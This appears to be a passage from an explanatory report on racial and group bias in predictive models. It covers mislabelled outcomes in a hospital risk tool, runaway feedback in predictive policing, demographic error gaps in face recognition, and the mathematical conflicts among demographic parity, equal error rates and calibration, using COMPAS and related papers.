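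These models took race as an input. If the developer removes it, the effect can be in either direction, because the extra searches of Black people then lower the estimated risk of everyone with similar recorded facts, and those people might be mostly white. Rambachan and Roth also assume that decision-makers are prejudiced in Becker's sense and that nobody adjusts the model for the missing outcomes. Stereotypes, or information that is less reliable for one group, could have other effects.

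The reversed bias in the example is still a bias, because the two groups carry contraband equally often and a police force that followed the model would search too many members of group A.

### Medical costs in place of illness

Rambachan and Roth's result also requires the label to be correct. The label is wrong when an officer plants evidence on Black people or ignores it on white people. In many areas, it is wrong more often for one group than another even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose that 20% of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 30% in the other. Then 12% of the first group and 6% of the second have a new arrest, and a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as twice as risky. Checking its predictions against later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because the same police make those arrests.

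Researchers need a second, better measure of the outcome to detect this kind of error. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had one for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), their study of a commercial model that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". This service gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

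The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model did not use race. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

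The model's cost forecasts were nearly unbiased. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

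The two findings are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Because of the gap in spending, a model that predicts costs accurately has to underestimate how ill Black patients are.

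To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure is probably more than a real model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance. A better guide is what happened when the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

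| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked highest, though none of the models used race. The illness model predicted costs less accurately, which matters only if the programme's purpose is to save money. Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the people enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

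The company that made the model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The company's national replication extends the finding beyond that centre, but not to other algorithms. Progress on finding similar errors elsewhere has been slower. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking health models in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit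 Racial Biases* (2025), by Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, proposes AEquity, a measure that uses learning curves to look for bias in a health dataset itself. Most earlier work had adjusted the model or its threshold instead.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A model's decisions can also determine what data it receives next. Police forces have used software to predict where crime will occur, sent officers there, and fed the crimes those officers found back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn of coloured balls.

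A town has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crimes in the other district that day. The chance of discovering a crime equals the district's true crime rate, so the officer is perfectly fair and competent.

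If the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With large starting numbers, it is almost certain to be close to the starting share. So if past prejudice has left 600 records from A and 300 from B, the police will keep sending the officer to A about two-thirds of the time, and about two-thirds of the crime they record will be there.

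If the crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. The 11% district's pile of balls grows a tenth faster relative to its size, so its share keeps rising towards 100%. The rise is slow when the rates are this close. If the two piles start equal, the 11% district will typically still have only about 60% of the balls when its pile has grown a hundredfold.

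Residents also report crimes, and these reports reach the police wherever the officer is. Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates, let w be the weight that the software gives to crimes discovered by officers, and let 1 − w be the weight on reports. The share x of patrols that go to A then settles at a solution of

w(λ_B − λ_A)x² − [w(λ_B − λ_A) + (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B)]x + (1 − w)λ_A = 0

With w = 1, the only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1, which is the runaway case. With w = 0, x is A's true share of crime. If the crime rates are 10% and 11% and the weights are equal, the busier district gets 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%, its share of crime. Including reported crime therefore reduces the runaway loop to a small distortion, provided that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

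Crime reports help less with offences that people seldom report, such as drug use. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016 for a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program. The two districts with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Health surveys implied a smaller difference in drug use, which would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district. When the urn simulation used only crimes discovered by police, it ended up sending all patrols there. PredPol's allocation fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle at the right share.

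Police can correct the problem by discarding some of the records. If they send 90% of patrols to A, they would discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, they would then keep the same number from each (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares without any change to PredPol's internal workings.

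The urn model represents districts rather than ethnic groups, so the loop produces ethnic bias only to the extent that the districts differ in ethnic make-up. A police chief who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last month creates the same loop without a computer.

### Too few faces

Even if every label is correct, a model can make more errors about a group because it was trained on too few examples of that group. Face recognition is the clearest example, because whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on how anyone behaves or on what the police chose to record.

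A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and counts two photographs as a match if their lists are similar enough. If most of the training photographs show white people, the model may learn to tell white faces apart while giving similar numbers to many different Black or Asian faces. If the similarity threshold is the same for everyone, the model will then wrongly match more strangers from those groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards agency that tests these models, such false matches occur even in good photographs and can result from having too few images of a group in the training data. The opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, depends more on the camera and lighting, which can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin.

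The gaps in false match rates are still large. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, reports how often one algorithm wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, using a single worldwide threshold. The rate was about 1 pair in 24,000 for Poland and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. False matches are more common when software searches a whole database, because it compares each face with thousands or millions of strangers. In Grother's search results for one algorithm, about 1 search in 16 for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

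Higher accuracy can shrink these gaps in face recognition in a way that is not possible for predictions of crime. If a model's error rates are 10% for one group and 2% for another, the gap is 8 percentage points. If both rates fall to a hundredth of that, the gap is 0.08 points, although one group's error rate is still five times the other's. A perfect model would have no gap. Nobody can build a perfect model of who will be rearrested, because the future is uncertain, but face recognition has come much closer to perfection. Grother describes two algorithms from 2014 that failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, and two from 2024 and 2025 that matched them easily.

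Britain has recently tested both old and new facial recognition software. Police there search the Police National Database for suspects' faces about 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec program they were using. At certain settings, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

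The program dated from 2020, and its maker had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory also tested Idemia's replacement. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the replacement has settings at which it is highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups. This is strong evidence that the software caused the gap, rather than anything about the faces. It also means equal treatment depends on which setting the police choose. A UK Parliament committee has since asked the government whether forces outside a pilot scheme still use the old program.

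Better overall accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that after the police changed their algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, but false positives were still more common for women and performance still varied by race. The rate of false matches also depends on the size of the database. In a March 2026 test of a live system made by Corsight, it rose from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 5,700 when the watchlist grew from 1,800 images to 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

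Police forces rely on trained staff to catch false matches, but people also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of faces. Grother lists a "novel demographic" among the conditions in which software most clearly outperforms people. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States had followed mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

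### When a model trained on historical data can be neutral

A model without an ethnicity column is unbiased in the sense that it doesn't use ethnicity, and it passes the narrow counterfactual test, even if every label in its training data records a prejudiced decision. Historical data alone cannot show whether it passes the broad test, because they don't show how people's lives would have differed if their ethnicity had been different.

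History matters most for the third meaning, equality of results or errors. The version that a developer can most realistically get from historical data is calibration to the true outcome, so that a score of 20% means a 20% chance in every group. A sufficiently flexible model will come close to this under five conditions:

- The label matches the outcome equally well in every group, as arrests and medical costs often do not.
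- The data show outcomes for a representative sample of people, or earlier decision-makers selected people using only facts that the model also has.
- The data include enough members of each group.
- The model's earlier decisions did not determine where the data came from, or the developer has corrected for this.
- The inputs predict the outcome in the same way in every group, or the model takes ethnicity as an input.

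"Unbiased" can mean ignoring race or being calibrated for each racial group, and a model usually can't do both when unequal policing makes prior convictions weaker evidence about Black defendants.

Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee equal selection rates or equal error rates. If one group actually misses court more often, accurate scores will put a larger share of its members above any threshold. Face recognition can still come close to equal error rates, because a good enough model makes very few errors about anyone.

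A developer can test some of these conditions. A second measure of the outcome can expose a bad label, as it did at the hospital. A random sample avoids the bias from past selection. If the officers in the search example had also searched every tenth person they stopped, regardless of behaviour, they would have found contraband on about 8.4% of that sample in both groups. But random searches impose on innocent people, and random lending would require a bank to lend to some applicants it expects to default. A court would have to release some defendants its judges consider dangerous, so Arnold and colleagues instead extrapolated from New York's most lenient judges.

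## Demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration: definitions and why they conflict

When one ethnic group misses court more often than another, even accurate risk scores usually lead to unequal detention rates and unequal error rates. Better data would not remove these differences, because they follow from arithmetic.

### The three criteria

In the formulas below, G is a person's ethnic group (A or B), Y is 1 if the outcome is true and 0 if not, S is the score, and D is 1 if the decision-maker flags the person.

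Demographic parity requires the decision-maker to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

This formula does not include the outcome, so an auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who repaid a loan or missed a hearing. That makes it practical, and many legal and professional frameworks rely on it (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*).

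Equal error rates do depend on the outcome. The false positive rates must match, and so must the true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Calibration compares people who have the same score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires this frequency to match the score, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that if only 20% of those people have the outcome in each group, the score meets only the weaker version.

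Some decision-makers see only a flag, not the score behind it. For them, the nearest equivalent of calibration is predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values in both groups. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score does not guarantee this. Suppose a calibrated score is used to flag everyone above 0.5, and everyone flagged has a score of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A flag is then right 90% of the time in group A and 60% in group B.

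According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers trying to define a fair educational or employment test in the 1960s and 1970s noticed that criteria like these can conflict. The argument over COMPAS revived the subject in 2016.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 ratings of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. It counted any rating above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had a higher-risk rating. Mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016) quotes this finding.

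Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, based its defence on the positive predictive value, which was similar for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), had also found this, with values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

The counts in ProPublica's data, which Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, lists, show how both sides could be right:

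| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 3,695 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend who were rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |

Of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher-risk, about 1,370 (63%) reoffended and about 800 did not. Northpointe in effect divided the 1,370 by all 2,174. ProPublica divided the 800 by the 1,794 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, about 350 had been rated higher-risk.

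ProPublica answered that the ratings might serve Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, but looked very different from the perspective of defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals. Critics also objected that a cut-off of 4 was too low. Chouldechova tried 7, which some critics preferred, and still found a significant imbalance in error rates.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem. ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds, though the base rates in the table are probably too high.

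### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and 500 in group A and 320 in group B will miss their hearing. A calibrated model gives each defendant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the court flags everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 500 people, 400 of whom miss the hearing | 200 people, 160 of whom miss it |
| Score of 0.2 | 500 people, 100 of whom miss the hearing | 800 people, 160 of whom miss it |
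| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 680, or 5.9% |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups: one in five high scorers attends in either group. But a member of group A who would have attended is more than three times as likely to be flagged. This is because group A has more high scorers, and therefore more mistaken flags, spread over fewer attenders.

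The court could raise the false positive rate in group B to match. The only people left to flag in that group have a score of 0.2, and the model cannot tell them apart, so the court would have to pick them at random. The table shows the effect of doing this on two scales, first to equalise the false positive rates and then to reach demographic parity:

| Whom the court flags | Number flagged | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | True positive rate |
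|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: high scorers | 500 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B: high scorers | 200 | 80% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Group B: high scorers and 15% of low scorers | 320 | 57.5% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Group B: high scorers and 37.5% of low scorers | 500 | 44% | 41.2% | 68.8% |

Equalising the false positive rates means flagging 120 more people, 96 of whom would have attended. Flags in group B are then right only 57.5% of the time, and the true positive rates still differ. Demographic parity requires flagging 300 extra people, 240 of them wrongly, and most flags in group B are then wrong.

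### Demographic parity and equal error rates

The same conflicts arise with any numbers, as long as the base rates differ. For this pair of criteria, the proof uses the same algebra as Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem about encoders, with a flag as the feature. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the difference between the shares flagged is

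(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

where p is a group's base rate. Demographic parity requires this to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the court flags people who will miss their hearing exactly as often as people who will attend.

Bargh and colleagues give an invented example in which a bank selects mortgage applications for a closer look, with applicants grouped by age. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In each group, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which satisfies both demographic parity and equal error rates. But a third of the experienced workers it selects would repay, and a tenth of the young ones, the same proportions as in the full pool of applicants, so its selection is no better than random at identifying who would repay.

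Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity here, because it would select exactly the applicants who will repay, and they make up a larger share of one group than of the other. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing base rates before imposing demographic parity or using it as a test.

### Demographic parity and calibration

If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. In group B, 200 people have a score of 0.8 and 800 have a score of 0.2, so the scores add up to 160 + 160 = 320, the number of people who miss their hearing. This holds for any calibrated score, because the scores of the people with a given score s add up to the number of them who have the outcome.

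If both groups had the same distribution of scores, every threshold would produce demographic parity. The average score would also be the same in both groups and, if the score were calibrated, so would the base rate. So when base rates differ, no calibrated score, not even a perfect one, can have the same distribution in both groups. The proof also works for ratings that are not probabilities, such as COMPAS's, if each rating is replaced with the frequency of the outcome among people given that rating.

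At a single threshold the two criteria can coexist, but only in a limited sense. Suppose the court picks 200 of group A's 500 high scorers at random and releases the rest. It now flags 200 people in each group, and 80% of the flags in each are right. But among the people it does not flag, 42.5% of group A miss their hearing (340 of 800), compared with 20% of group B. In general, a group's base rate is

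q × PPV + (1 − q) × m

where q is the share flagged, PPV is the positive predictive value and m is the share of unflagged people for whom the outcome is true. Two groups with the same q, PPV and m must have the same base rate.

### Equal error rates and calibration

This was the conflict in the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova's proof deals with flags. True positives make up p × TPR of a group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives among flagged people is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

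FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for group B. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. If the model also flagged 80% of the people in group B who miss their hearing, with flags as reliable as before, the false positive rate in group B would rise to 9.4%, still less than half of group A's.

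The formula also splits the gap that ProPublica found, a false positive rate about 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, into three factors. The difference in base rates of recorded reoffending contributes a factor of 1.6. The true positive rates, 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, contribute another 1.4, and the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants multiplies the total by 0.85. The difference in recorded reoffending therefore accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

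Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any threshold. Let x be the average score among people for whom the outcome is false, and y the average among people for whom it is true. Their version of equal error rates requires x to be the same in both groups, and y as well. Since a calibrated score averages to the base rate,

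(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). For a given x and y, only one value of p can satisfy this, unless x = 0 and y = 1. In that case the score is always 0 for people who will attend and always 1 for people who will not, so it predicts perfectly. In the example, x is 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B, while y is 0.68 and 0.50.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the exact probability of the outcome for every file. They also cover files that reveal the person's group. So neither perfect historical data nor permission to use ethnicity would resolve the conflict.

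Some philosophers have proposed weakening calibration to "base rate tracking", which requires only that the average score minus the base rate be the same in each group. Stewart and colleagues show that scores can meet this condition without being calibrated. In one of their examples, two-thirds of the Asian group and one-third of the Hispanic group have the outcome, and the scores are 5/6 for every Asian person and 1/2 for every Hispanic person. Both averages are too high by 1/6.

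The weaker criterion still conflicts with equal error rates. The average score minus the base rate is

x − p(x + 1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, this can match only when the base rates are equal or when x + 1 − y = 0, which again means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues get the same result comparing ratios instead of differences. A developer therefore can't avoid the conflict by accepting a score that overestimates everyone's risk equally.

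### Equal base rates and perfect prediction

If both groups have the same base rate, a model can meet all three criteria, but it will not necessarily do so. A model that gave everyone a score equal to that base rate would meet all three but would be useless. A useful model can also meet them if its scores have the same distribution in both groups among people who will attend, and likewise among people who will not.

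Perfect prediction reconciles calibration with equal error rates, but not with demographic parity. The result about flags also has a minor exception. If the court flags only people who are certain to miss their hearing, the false positive rate is zero and the predictive value is 100% in every group, even if the court fails to flag half of those who will miss it.

The base rates in these proofs are the rates of whatever outcome the auditor measures. If the auditor uses rearrests to measure reoffending, unequal policing can therefore create the conflict even when the groups reoffend equally often.

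Base rates can also change in response to the decisions, since people may behave differently if they know how a court or a tax office picks its targets. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models such responses and shows that some rules achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face different costs and the decision-maker has different information about them. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses make the base rates equal. The result therefore describes a way to reach the equal-base-rate exception, though so far it has been shown only in a model.

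### Calibrated scores, equal-error decisions

The proofs apply when a single score or flag has to meet two criteria at once. A court can instead require its scores to be calibrated and its decisions to have equal error rates. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example with two groups of 50 people, in which the outcome is true for 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second. A model flags all of these people and a fifth of the others in each group, so the error rates are equal. It then gives flagged people a score of 95% in the first group and 56% in the second, and gives everyone else zero. These scores are calibrated because they match the actual frequencies. But a judge who saw only the flag would not know that it is much more likely to be correct in the first group.

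*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* credits Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar with working out exactly when such scores exist. The size of the trade-off depends on the data. In the example of groups A and B, the court could equalise both error rates, at 13.5% and 54%, by flagging 338 of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and 65 of group B's low scorers. It would then release 162 people in group A with a score of 0.8 and detain 65 in group B with a score of 0.2. Flags would be right 80% of the time in group A and 65% of the time in group B.

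A court that cares more about what a flag means can instead equalize predictive values across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that do this for both flagged and unflagged people. Real scores are only roughly calibrated, but the paper proves that the resulting gaps in predictive value are at most twice the largest calibration error. If no score is off by more than 3 percentage points, the gaps cannot exceed 6 points.

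### Giving up one of the error rates

A developer might keep calibration and equalise only the false positive rate, which was ProPublica's main concern. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied this compromise, using average scores to measure error rates, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. They showed that it is sometimes possible, but that even the best method makes predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, and the group's average error rises until it matches the other group's.

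In the two-group example, people who will attend their hearing have an average score of 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B. To raise the group B average for these people to 0.32, the developer would have to give everyone in group B the same score, 0.32, and the model would no longer distinguish between them. Equalising the average score of people who miss their hearing would likewise require giving everyone in group A the same score, 0.5.

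Even that would not be enough with COMPAS. Pleiss and colleagues found that equalising the false positive measure would require predictions for white defendants that were worse than assigning each of them the group's base rate, which is impossible for a calibrated score. On income data comparing men and women, they could equalise the false negative measure, but the gap in false positives grew. The compromise had little downside only on heart disease data comparing middle-aged and older adults, where the criterion was a weighted sum of the two kinds of error and was already nearly equal between the groups.

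Pleiss and colleagues themselves object to the method because it withholds information about people at random and helps nobody in the other group. They advise developers to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Improving the predictions for the group with more errors would narrow the gap without harming anyone, but this requires better data about that group.

### How close the criteria can come

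Error rates do not need to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score that nearly meets their conditions must also be close to one of the two exceptions, but a developer cannot tell from their theorem how much inequality to expect in a particular case.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search through combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values for two groups. When they required exact equality, they found combinations only where the base rates were the same. When they allowed differences of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations for base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20. They found more when the base rates were near 50% and when the predictive value was high.

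They then looked for real examples in five datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes and the US census. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they found a set of people to flag that kept all three measures close to equal. One success was a census question about travel time, where base rates ranged from 49% for white people to 69% for Black people. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

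These results are less encouraging than they look. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag. They showed that a suitable list of people exists, but left open whether a model could find it from the information available beforehand. A margin of 5 points also allows large ratios between error rates when few people are flagged, and ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 4% fall within the margin, although one is four times the other.

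Their work does show that much smaller gaps than those in Broward County are compatible with the impossibility proofs. For example, a tool could have predictive values of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, and true positive rates of 50% and 55%. With ProPublica's base rates, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 28.5% and 23.8%, so Bell and colleagues would count all three measures as close enough. COMPAS had gaps of about 20 points in both error rates. This doesn't show that anyone could build the fairer tool from what courts know about defendants, and such a tool would identify fewer of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend than COMPAS did.

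### The same limits on human judgment

The proofs about flags use only the counts of true and false positives and true and false negatives. Anyone who makes yes-or-no decisions produces these counts, whatever their method. Miconi therefore stresses that the result applies to all predictors, "whether algorithmic or human", and Kleinberg and colleagues say the same about scores.

Suppose a doctor is looking for a disease that affects 10% of one ethnic group and 1% of another. In both groups, the doctor recognises 90% of cases and wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of healthy people. When the doctor suspects the disease, they are right 67% of the time in the first group but only 15% of the time in the second. This difference involves no prejudice. If the doctor required stronger evidence in the second group to make the suspicions equally reliable, more of its sick members would go undiagnosed.

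Miconi also measures harshness by the number of people flagged for each person who actually has the outcome, a ratio people often use informally. The doctor suspects 135 people for every 100 real cases in the first group, and 585 in the second. COMPAS gave 114 higher-risk ratings for every 100 Black defendants who reoffended, and 88 for every 100 white defendants who did. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor that equalises the error rates, the predictive values or the harshness must leave some of the other measures unequal.

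Therefore, if a court abandons a risk tool because its false positive rates are unequal, going back to judges will not give it decisions that meet every criterion. The judges' error rates may be more or less equal than the tool's, and the court can find out only by measuring them.

Miconi also warns against using the mathematics as "a cover for obvious injustices". The proofs show that some inequality is unavoidable when base rates differ, but a decision-maker can easily add to it. In the earlier example of police searches, the officers could have met all three criteria by applying the same standard to both groups, so the proofs don't justify any of the difference in how often they searched each group.

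## Which criterion, if any, measures bias

When base rates differ, no imperfect decision-maker can meet every criterion, so failing one does not prove bias. Some criteria may measure bias while others measure something else. One way to test a criterion is to look for a biased decision-maker that passes it or an unbiased one that fails it.

### Four hard cases

Even a perfect predictor, which is hard to call biased, violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. In the earlier example, 500 people in group A and 320 in group B will miss their hearing. To restore parity, the court would have to detain 180 people in group B who it knows will attend, or release 180 people in group A who it knows will not.

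A careless employer, by contrast, can satisfy demographic parity. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 30 in each would do the job well. The employer interviews group A carefully and hires 20 people, 18 of whom do the job well. It hires 20 people from group B by drawing lots, and 6 of them do the job well. It has hired both groups at the same rate, but a capable applicant had a 60% chance of being hired in group A and a 20% chance in group B. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) mentions such arbitrary selection as a known weakness of demographic parity.

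Treating everyone alike can produce unequal error rates. The court in the earlier example used one threshold for both groups, yet its false positive rate was 20% in group A and 5.9% in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A court's treatment of people close to the threshold reveals its standard, but its error rate also depends on people far from the threshold. If the police arrested another 320 members of group B on flimsy grounds, all of them certain to attend court, that group's false positive rate would fall from 5.9% to 4% without any change in the court's decisions.

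Calibration has the opposite weakness, because a lender can discriminate using calibrated scores. Suppose 5% of people with good credit records default, as do 35% of people with poor records, whatever their ethnicity. In the south of a city, half the applicants have good records, so 20% default. In the north, five in six have good records, so 10% default. The lender ignores credit records, gives everyone their neighbourhood's default rate as a score, and refuses anyone above 15%. If the mix of records within each neighbourhood is the same for every ethnic group, the scores are calibrated. But if 800 of 1,000 minority applicants live in the south, the lender refuses 400 minority applicants with good records, while accepting everyone in the north, including those with poor records. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, and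 add that an inexperienced developer could do the same by accident.

| Case | Does it seem biased? | Demographic parity | Equal error rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | No | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Careless employer | Yes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Same threshold, different spread of risk | No | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Lender scoring by neighbourhood | Yes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

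(For the employer, who gives no scores, the last column compares how often the people hired turned out well.)

If the second column is right, demographic parity gives the wrong answer in three of the four cases. Equal error rates wrongly indicate bias in one case, and calibration misses one case of bias.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a rule about procedure. The decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using ethnicity if that helps, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. This rule gives the expected answer in all four cases, but an auditor cannot check it from outcomes alone. To catch the lender, the auditor must know that credit records were available. They also accept that the rule has exceptions. For example, a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

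### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden turned this method into a general argument. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are weighted, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A predictor has to say whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, reports that number as the score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

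1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every perfectly fair predictor meets it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. The coin predictor can violate demographic parity, equal error rates and every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven, except calibration.
4. Therefore none of those criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

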